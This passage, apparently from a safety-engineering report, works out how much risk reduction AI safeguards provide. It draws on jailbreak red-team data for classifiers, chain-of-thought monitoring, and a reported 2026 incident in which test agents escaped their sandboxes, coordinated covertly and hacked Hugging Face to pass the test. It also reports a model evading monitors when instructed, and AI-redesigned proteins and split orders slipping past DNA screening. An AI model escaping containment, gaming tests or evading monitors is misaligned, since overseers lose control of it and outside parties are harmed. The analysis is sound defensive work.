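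| Logging | The record is missing or doesn't identify the account | The operator |
| Review | The reviewer misses a harmful exchange or clears it | The operator, by planting known cases |
| Account action | The suspension comes after the harm, or the customer returns under another name | The operator in part, since it may never learn of the harm |

A tester outside the company can tell only whether a useful answer comes back. This is enough to measure how often the model and filters as a whole fail, but not how much protection each provides, because only the operator can switch them off one at a time. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes testing safeguards individually, which shows where a weakness is, and testing them together, which can reveal problems that appear only in combination.

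The last three steps usually come too late to stop the answer that triggered them. They reduce the risk from the customer's later requests only if someone reviews the logs and acts on them, so logging without review does not count as risk reduction.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), had language models generate examples of both, and trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. In an automated test in 2025, Anthropic reported that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The filters' own risk reduction factor in that test was therefore

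$$\frac{0.86}{0.044} \approx 20$$

This happens to be what the developer in the example needed. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, and a real attacker can try something else after each failure.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's own service, and that running the model with them took 23.7% more computation.

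In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in this design and built three successors. The main weakness was that each classifier read only half of the exchange. Attackers exploited this, because an answer can look harmless without the question. However, disguising a request or an answer tends to make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises. A filter can therefore reduce the harm somewhat even when an attacker evades it, though the gap between the two disguised scores suggests that better disguises would reduce the model's capability less.

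The first successor checks the answer together with the question. The second saves computation by checking every exchange with a small classifier and passing only suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger one. The third replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

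Anthropic compared the designs by paying people to find jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters (first row = 100) |
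|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are clearly large. If the filters in the first row need about as much computation as those of 2025, the final design would add a little under 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figures are also low. Anthropic measured the figure for the final design by running it on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of exchanges, and the true share may be lower because some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. However, wrongful refusals would not be spread evenly, because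 the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. If each attempt had been equally likely to find a weakness in the first and last designs, the last design would still have had at most one of the 14 weaknesses about 15% of the time by chance. The questions and payment rules also differed in some rounds.

OpenAI uses similar techniques. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The same post reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result should be credited to training, because it measures the model's own refusals.

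### From a red-team result to a failure fraction

Risk reduction is better measured over one attacker's whole campaign than per attempt, because an attacker who has found a weakness can use it repeatedly, however many attempts failed first. One weakness in 198,000 attempts therefore does not amount to a risk reduction factor of 198,000.

Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail for a rough conversion. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one success took 30 hours. Suppose that every campaign lasted 30 hours. There would then have been

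$$\frac{1{,}736}{30} \approx 58$$

campaigns, of which one succeeded, for a factor of about 58. One success in 58 is also compatible with a true failure fraction as high as 9%, or a factor of 11. Real testers don't divide their time this evenly, so the calculation gives an order of magnitude at best. Still, the result is thousands of times smaller than the one from counting attempts.

This factor covers the model's refusals and the filters together, since the testers had to get past both. Entering 58 for the filters and another 10 for refusals would count the refusals twice. In the biological example, data filtering left 200 useful answers a year and the target was one, so refusals and filters together needed a factor of 200. If each of those answers came from a separate 30-hour campaign, other measures would have to provide a factor of 3.4 on the central estimate and 18 on the cautious one.

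A red-team result has further limits as evidence about ordinary use. It applies to people with the testers' skills, tools and patience. Paid testers are probably better at breaking filters than most people who misuse a model, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the payment programme used automated tools and substantial effort to break the two-stage design completely, after the paid testers had failed to. The test also used eight fixed questions about weapons, so it does not measure how well the same filters would stop cyberattacks. The result also stops holding once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, at least until the operator repairs the filter.

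A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. It proves that a weakness exists, while a failed search only puts a limit on how easily people like the testers could find one.

### Monitoring and the time to respond

A monitor that detects an attack reduces the risk only if someone, or some automatic mechanism, then stops it in time. Let $d$ be the share of harmful activity that the monitor detects and $r$ the share of detected cases in which the response arrives before the harm. Then

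$$\text{failure fraction} = 1 - d \times r$$

For example, a monitor that detects 95% of harmful activity has a failure fraction of 0.05 if every response is in time, which gives a risk reduction factor of 20. If only half of the responses are in time, the failure fraction rises to 0.525 and the factor falls to 1.9. Perfect detection would then raise the factor only to 2, so the operator would gain much more from responding faster than from improving the detector.

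Human review is slow partly because of the number of false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 100 exchanges are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. An employee who spends ten minutes on each flag can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the operator needs over 100 reviewers to keep up. If the operator suspends accounts automatically instead, nearly all of the suspended customers will have done nothing wrong. The flag rate is from Anthropic's final design, and the other numbers are illustrative.

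Reviewers can do better by looking at accounts instead of single exchanges. The testers of that design averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or about 3,400 in 30 hours. If the operator suspended accounts after 100 blocked requests, again an illustrative figure, such an attacker would need about 34 accounts. That requirement hardly matters if accounts are free and anonymous, but it could matter a great deal if each one requires a verified identity or a payment record. The credit given to account suspension therefore depends on the checks required to open an account.

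OpenAI increasingly relies on monitors that read an agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. With Astra, classifiers check the reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. Customers using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be asked to review the action before the task continues. In other products, the task stops. OpenAI expects the classifiers to interrupt some legitimate work.

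Automation solves most of the timing problem but not the detection problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen this evasion mainly under such instructions, and its other tests found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, an operator can't apply one model's detection rate to the next, for the same reason that it can't carry over the credit for training.

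### Limiting access to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, so the company released it in stages. It went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, then to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to use a second programme, Daybreak Blue, to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. The standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

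An access limit mainly reduces the number of attacks that the other measures have to stop, because fewer attackers can reach the dangerous capability. Filters still miss the same share of the attacks that remain. Access limits are therefore useful against attacks that a filter can hardly recognise, such as those in which every request resembles ordinary security work.

The credit is easy to overestimate, because the people whom the operator turns away can still use the standard version. Suppose that 1,000 attackers want help and that vetting wrongly admits 1% of them to the full version. The other 990 attack the standard version, whose safeguards fail against 5%. The number who get help is

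$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 + 990 \times 0.05 = 59.5$$

The vetting stops 99% of attackers from getting the full version, but it reduces the number who get help by a factor of about 17, not 100, because most of the successful attackers get help from the standard version after the vetting turns them away. Improving the vetting further would therefore accomplish little here. If nobody had the full version, 50 attackers would get help, so the programme adds 9.5 in exchange for whatever the defenders achieve with the full version. All of these numbers are illustrative.

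The 1% is also very hard to measure. An operator can test its screening with fake applicants, but an attacker may use a real company's credentials or take over the account of a tester who has already passed. The operator learns about such cases only when something else reveals them.

### Containment

Filters and account checks protect against people who misuse a model. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested, so the operator also needs *containment*, which limits the computers, networks and passwords the agent can reach. Operators usually run the agent's commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Containment fails when the agent affects something outside those limits.

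The Frontier Model Forum classes both sandboxing and user verification as access controls. An allocation should list them separately because they act on different hazardous events. Verifying an honest customer's identity, for example, does not stop an agent from exceeding that customer's instructions.

Containment can prevent harmful behaviour without having to recognise it. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a company there, whatever its reasons. This matters because tests of an agent's behaviour can disagree. OpenAI gave Astra very hard cyber tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby, and Astra never tried to reach them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra attacked systems outside its scope. With containment, an operator depends less on knowing which test better predicts the agent's behaviour.

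But useful agents need connections to outside services, as when a programming agent installs software, and each service an agent can reach is a possible way out of the sandbox. A sandbox's failure fraction also rises as agents get better at finding flaws in software, so sandboxes are least reliable for agents with strong hacking skills, the agents that most need containing.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

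In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws by running them as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Some agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. The main model was an internal research prototype, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

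OpenAI reduced the safeguards because filters that block hacking would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe what was missing.

| Measure | During the test |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber tasks | Off |
| System prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and software from the commercial products | Replaced by simpler research versions |
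| Automatic review of risky actions by another model | Absent |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | Not running, although it covered many training runs and most internal coding |
| Network isolation | On, but agents could use an internal service for installing software |
| Ordinary security monitoring | On |

Prevention therefore depended almost entirely on isolation. The installation service had internet access, and agents found previously unknown flaws in it that gave them access too. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Greenblatt's summary (2026) of an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents used this channel. Because the agents shared what they learned, an isolation measure that might have contained a single agent had to withstand their combined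 knowledge.

The test also increased the number of attempts to get out. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the channel were among these 198. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that the agents doing the most reasoning drove the incident.

The remaining measure, ordinary security monitoring, did raise an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, about activity that staff traced to the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the installation service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with some restrictions, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents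 to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. In the formula for monitoring, $d$ was reasonably high and $r$ was zero.

Most public information about the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the outside investigators could examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June.

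OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. In a test it created afterwards, the commercial system prompt and software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor that can exceed 100. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. This evidence is useful, but OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and the factor of 100 isn't an average. The reduction also depends on the system prompt, so a deployer who replaces OpenAI's prompt with a short one of its own can't assume the same protection.

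The company also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. By then it had used the incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour, so this is partly a test on a case they were adjusted to catch. The new response rules are easier to assess. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That hour fits comfortably within a day's warning, provided that staff do stop the run, which they had two weeks to do in June.

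### Planning for safeguards that are switched off

Plant engineers also switch off protective functions, for example to test them or to start up a process that would otherwise trip an alarm. IEC's 1997 text requires a plan for these periods. The plan has to specify the constraints needed to prevent an unsafe state, reduce demands on the protective system or limit the consequences, such as constraints on how the plant runs while a function isn't working. It should also cover when staff may bypass a function, who may authorise it, and how staff return to normal operation and confirm that they have.

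A note on routine testing adds the stricter condition that engineers should consider temporarily disabling a safety system only if a demand on it during that time is very unlikely. If they can't ensure this, they may need to install extra sensors and actuators to keep the plant protected.

OpenAI's test was almost the reverse of that condition. OpenAI removed the safeguards against hacking when it instructed over a thousand agents to hack. It hadn't ignored the problem, since the isolated environment was a constraint of the kind IEC requires. But the isolation had to compensate for every missing measure, and no one reconsidered whether it could in response to the alerts in June and July.

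A capability test can be run with a monitor that only observes and alerts somebody, because the agent's behaviour doesn't change until a person stops the run. OpenAI later tested Astra with its safeguards in this observation-only mode. The objection that the comparison is unfair because safeguards make a capability test impossible therefore applies to classifiers that block requests, but not to such monitors.

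A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a group of agents requires a total risk reduction factor of 10,000 against attacks on outside systems. In normal service, the system prompt and surrounding software supply a factor of 100, and monitoring with a quick response supplies a factor of 10. "Fewer demands" means removing tasks that no model has solved.

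| Case | Prompt and software | Monitoring and response | Fewer demands | Left for isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 100 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Test with only isolation | none | none | none | 10,000 |
| Test with observation-only monitoring | none | 10 | none | 1,000 |
| The same, without the unsolved tasks | none | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The same sandbox that is good enough for normal service falls short by a factor of 1,000 in the second row. The hardest tasks help to show the upper limit of a model's ability, so removing them means testers learn less about that limit. A tester who needs these tasks could run them separately, with fewer agents and no installation service.

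OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk work and setting clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. If those rules had been in place on 5 July, someone would have had to decide, before testing resumed, whether a rebuilt installation service was enough to contain agents that had just taken over the old one.

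## When defences outside the AI system can be counted

In the biological example, refusals and filters together reduced the risk by a factor of about 58, which left a factor of 3.4 for other measures, or 18 on the cautious estimate. Some of that could come from *external risk reduction*, meaning measures outside the AI system that its operator doesn't control. Examples are a company checking DNA orders, a health authority containing an outbreak and a software maker repairing a security flaw. The AI developer can't adjust these measures and usually can't test them.

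To count them, the developer has to set the target for attacks instead of useful answers from the model. Suppose that one useful answer in 1,000 leads to an extra attack if no supplier screens its orders. The 200 useful answers a year that remain after data filtering then lead to 0.2 attacks a year. If the tolerable frequency is one attack in 1,000 years, the necessary risk reduction is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.001}{0.001} = 200$$

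as before. These numbers are illustrative.

### Background difficulty and measures that limit harm

Only one answer in 1,000 leads to an attack because biological weapons are hard to make. Most people who try lack the laboratory skills or the materials, or they give up. The figure of 0.2 attacks a year already accounts for this difficulty, so a developer that counted it again as a further factor of 10 would overstate the protection tenfold.

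Background difficulty can also decrease. US Senator Ossoff (2026) quotes an open letter in which researchers and AI executives see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. If one answer in 200 led to an attack, the necessary risk reduction would rise to a factor of 1,000, even if nobody had removed a safeguard.

Because many suppliers already screen, the estimate has to assume that none do. If analysts derive the one in 1,000 figure from recent experience, it already includes the effect of this screening, and the developer can count only later improvements.

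DNA screening can stop an attempt, whereas outbreak response begins after an attack has happened. Whether each counts depends on the target:

| | Example | If the target is for attacks | If the target is for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background difficulty | Laboratory skill | Part of the risk without safeguards | Part of the risk without safeguards |
| Measure that stops an attempt | DNA screening | Counts | Counts |
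| Measure that limits the harm | Outbreak response | Doesn't count | Counts |

Even when the developer sets a target for deaths, the credit for outbreak response depends on how the target is worded. Suppose the response halves the deaths in every outbreak. If the target is an average number of deaths per year, the response gets credit for reducing risk by a factor of 2. But if the target is the frequency of events with more than 50 deaths, an outbreak that kills 5,000 people instead of 10,000 still counts as one event, so the response gets no credit for it.

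### How DNA screening works and who does it

Laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, who make and ship it within days. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. They compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. If an order matches something dangerous, the supplier investigates before deciding whether to fill the order.

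Much of this screening is voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack points out that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. He is an executive at a DNA supplier that belongs to the industry's screening consortium. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34%, so American rules alone would leave a large gap.

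Quoted coverage figures can be targets. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An allocation made today can't use these as current values. It also needs the share of attackers' orders that reach a screening supplier, which may be quite different from the share of suppliers that screen.

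### The legal position in 2026

Companies began to develop screening after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of US federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace this framework.

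The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements. Federally funded laboratories must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attacks. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

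Privately funded buyers are exempt. Suppliers who serve both exempt and non-exempt buyers might screen everyone, but they don't have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration can also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

Two bills would go further. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that the House bill, introduced on 31 August, went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one law covering all suppliers and to enact it early in the next Congress.

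The UK, the EU and New Zealand have similar efforts under way. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

### The test with AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it could miss a protein with a new sequence but the same function. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers used three freely available AI models to generate 76,080 sequences imitating 72 dangerous proteins, mostly toxins. They used another AI tool to predict how the new proteins would fold, as a sign of whether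 they might still work. Then they gave the sequences to four developers of screening software.

The figures below come from three accounts of the project. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* covers the natural proteins. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) gives the two rates for all redesigned versions. The project's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives the last figure.

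| Sequences | Software | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proteins | Before the repair | Nearly all |
| All AI-redesigned versions | Before, one product | About 23% |
| All AI-redesigned versions | After, average of the products | 72% |
| Redesigned versions judged more likely to work | After, average of the products | 97% |

The second and third rows don't measure the same thing, since one is for a single product and the other is an average. The last row is the most relevant to an allocation, because a protein that doesn't work harms nobody. But the researchers made no proteins, so this figure relies on computer predictions of which ones would work.

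*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get past the repaired software by ordering a gene in pieces. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides. Two of the four products recognised fragments reliably down to about 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers used only sequences that at least three products had flagged when whole, so the results show whether cutting up a sequence hides it, not the detection rate for everything an attacker might order.

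They also found that one product flagged almost no fragments that shared less than about 30% of their sequence with the natural protein. Current AI models seem largely unable to design working proteins that different, but if they learn to, this kind of software will stop being effective. Replacements would have to predict what a sequence does, and none is ready for use.

### How much credit screening could get

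Let $c$ be the share of attackers' orders that reach a screening supplier and $d$ the share of those that the supplier recognises and refuses. Then

$$\text{failure fraction} = 1 - c \times d$$

Suppose $c$ is 80% and $d$ is 90%, illustrative values close to the targets for 2030. The failure fraction is then 0.28, which gives a risk reduction factor of 3.6. This would just cover the missing factor of 3.4 in the biological example, but not the cautious figure of 18. Perfect recognition would raise the factor only to 5. If instead every supplier screened and the software recognised 97% of dangerous orders, the factor would be 33. Once the software is reasonably good, increasing coverage matters more than improving the software further.

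The calculation assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will order from one of them, and the factor for that attacker is 1. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

Attackers can also try again. With three independent orders to different suppliers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

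$$1 - 0.72^3 \approx 0.63$$

and the factor falls to 1.6. Reporting can prevent this. Under the new US policy, verified screening systems will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the authorities always stopped an attacker after the first refusal, the chance of success would stay at 28%.

Operating records can't confirm such figures, because real demands are too rare. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News. Evidence about screening therefore has to come from tests with fake orders.

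### Early access for defenders

Defenders can protect against cyberattacks by removing the flaws that attackers would exploit. A developer first gives a capable model to people who maintain or protect widely used software. They use it to search for flaws, the software's makers write patches, and users install them. When the model becomes widely available, attackers who use it find fewer unpatched flaws. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI is taking it with GPT-6 Astra through its Daybreak programme.

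The limit on who may use the model is a deployment control, while the repairs are external risk reduction because other companies write and install them. The repairs remain in place after the developer lifts the limit, and they protect against attackers who use a different model or no model. But the developer can count only repairs made because of early access, since past attack rates already reflect the victims' existing defences.

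The credit depends on the share of flaws that defenders find before attackers do, the share of those that software makers repair, and the share of systems on which users have installed the repairs. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers would use, makers repair 90% of these, and in each 30-day period users install the repairs on half of the systems that still lack them.

| Wait between repair and wide release | Systems with the repairs | Attacks that still succeed | Risk reduction factor |
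|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 30 days | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 87.5% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 180 days | 98.4% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 28% | 3.6 |

In the first row, early access alone has no effect, even though defenders have found most of the flaws. Later, searching more helps more than waiting longer. If defenders found 95% of the flaws, the factor after 90 days would be about 4, which is higher than the table's factor for an unlimited wait.

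Users have been slow to install repairs even for serious flaws. Microsoft published a repair for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. About two months later, WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, spread through the same flaw and infected more than 200,000 computers. Publishing a repair can also increase the risk to people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

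Repairing the DNA screening software was easier to organise. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the company's researchers became concerned in autumn 2023, tested their sequences with two leading suppliers, then worked in confidence with companies that make the software. They modelled the process on how security teams handle previously unknown software flaws, and published in October 2025. They needed only a handful of companies to update their systems, whereas a flaw in an operating system may require action from millions of users. Even so, Ticong reports that most, but not all, of the software vendors issued upgrades.

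### Societal adaptation and the waiting period

Early access is one form of *societal adaptation*, which means changing the world around AI so that a given capability causes less harm. The main argument for adaptation is that capabilities spread. The first company to build a dangerous capability can restrict access, but competitors will catch up, and once somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, no operator can filter its answers or close a user's account. ChinaTalk makes this point about China, where more developers release open models. A DNA supplier can still refuse an order, whichever model the customer used.

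Adaptation also helps with hazards that a model can't recognise, such as phishing emails. A company that confirms every new bank account by telephone can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI model wrote the email.

However, adaptation takes longer when defenders need to do physical work. A software fix can reach a computer in minutes, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured. Small hospitals and local authorities may not have the staff to adapt at all. A developer can't assume that a defence exists just because building it would be sensible.

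These arguments support a waiting period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The wait reduces risk because defenders finish work during it, so an allocation shouldn't list the wait and the resulting repairs separately. The developer also controls only its own release. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model after 30 days, the factor in the table is then 1.6, even if the first developer planned to wait 180 days.

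Waiting also keeps the model from legitimate customers, including defenders the developer didn't select. A volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may need the model more than a large security company does. Tying release to the share of systems repaired would help more than setting a date, because a date can arrive before anybody has installed the fixes. But the developer would then need data from the software makers, and competitors might still release their models first.

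### Conditions for credit

DNA screening and early access suggest four conditions for crediting an external measure in an AI allocation.

A measure can be counted only if it already works. A developer releasing a model in 2026 can't count the US purchasing rules as though they were fully in force, or count the two bills or the targets for 2030. It can repeat the allocation when these measures take effect. It also can't count the discovery of a flaw until someone has repaired it.

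The defence must also act on the hazardous event in question. DNA screening doesn't prevent an attack with a nerve agent, or with a pathogen stolen from a laboratory. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that someone could in theory build harmful constructs without using any pathogen's sequence, which screening against lists of known pathogens wouldn't catch. If a fifth of attackers can avoid screening in such ways (an illustrative figure), screening can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 5, however well suppliers screen.

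A measure can be counted only if someone has tested it against people who try to defeat it. Before the Microsoft test, a developer could have credited screening because it worked on natural proteins, and would have badly overestimated how well it caught redesigned ones. Test results also need an expiry date. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will limit access to pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

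Finally, the measure's operator must know that others rely on it. IEC requires a maintenance agreement with the operators of external facilities, and this agreement must also include those responsible for ordinary systems that could place demands on the safety systems. For DNA screening, the AI model would be one of those ordinary systems, since a more capable model could lead to more dangerous orders. In the spirit of this rule, suppliers should tell developers when screening gets worse, and developers should tell suppliers before releasing a model that could make screening harder.

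The nearest public example of this is FAI's letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), whose signatories include the heds of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. But the letter is a call for legislation. Suppliers can't learn from it that a developer has credited them with a factor of 3.6, and it doesn't oblige them to report faults.

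Such an agreement would have to deal with secrecy. The Microsoft team kept the flaw in the screening software confidential while companies repaired it, for good reason, but an AI developer outside the group could have gone on crediting the software at its old detection rate. Coverage figures raise a similar problem. A developer needs them for its allocation, but they would also help an attacker choose a supplier. The parties could exchange these figures in confidence, or a public body could hold them and tell developers only how much credit to use.

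### Who pays for the credit

Counting external measures can shift costs to people who don't share in the developer's revenue. Gammack writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally makes suppliers turn away business. ChinaTalk presents it as an advantage that this burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. Taxpayers fund much of the response to an outbreak. In the biological example, refusals and filters must reduce risk by a factor of 200 if the developer ignores screening, but by only 56 if it takes a credit of 3.6 for screening. A developer that used the credit to weaken its filters would save money, while the public would lose the extra protection. This comes close to the risk transfer that Ziosi and colleagues do not count as mitigation.

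The reply is that leaving out a real defence misstates the risk. The developer would overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of 3.6 and might refuse legitimate virologists to prevent attacks that suppliers already stop. If screening got worse, the developer would also have no entry for it to correct, so nobody there would have a reason to check whether the filters were still sufficient.

The reply is correct about the calculation but doesn't settle who should pay. The factor is the same whether suppliers, developers or taxpayers fund the screening, and a developer that relies on it could pay for some of the tests. The objection is also weaker for DNA screening than for outbreak response, because major American suppliers have asked for a law covering the whole market. They would bear the cost, but competitors could no longer undercut them by skipping the checks.

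A developer can take credit for outside defences without shifting the burden of safety onto others if it reports its own risk reduction separately and follows the ALARP principle. In the example, the developer's refusals and filters reduce risk by a factor of 58, and DNA screening reduces it by a further factor of 3.6. If screening later improved to a factor of 10, the developer could meet the overall target with a factor of only 20. Under ALARP, it would have to keep the 58 unless the cost of keeping it was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the public would gain from the better screening.

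## Combining the layers when their failures are linked

A developer with a failure fraction for each measure still has to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose that 100 capable groups a year try to use a hosted model to prepare a biological attack, and that the tolerable number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one in a century. Refusals fail against 0.1 of these attempts, the output filter against 0.05, account suspension against 0.2 and DNA screening against 0.1. Multiplying everything gives

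$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

successes a year, so the measures just meet the target. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the later variations on this allocation.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the measures fail independently, so that a group that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the filter. A *common cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several measures, makes the true figure higher than the product. Security advice often doesn't address whether failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection a layer provides.

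### The five conditions in clause 7.6

IEC's 1997 text sets five conditions, and engineers may treat measures as independent without further analysis only if the measures meet all of them:

- They use totally different approaches to achieve the same result.
- They use different types of equipment.
- They share no parts, services or support systems, such as a power supply, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously.
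- They share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.
- They are physically far enough apart that a foreseeable failure doesn't affect more than one of them.

The relief valve and the electronic shutdown on a pressure vessel can meet all five conditions. The pressure itself opens the valve, so the valve needs no sensor or electricity. But the pair would fail the fourth condition if one technician tested both with the same badly calibrated gauge. IEC adds that when the consequences are particularly severe, even very different measures need special precautions against rare shared causes, such as an earthquake or an aircraft crash.

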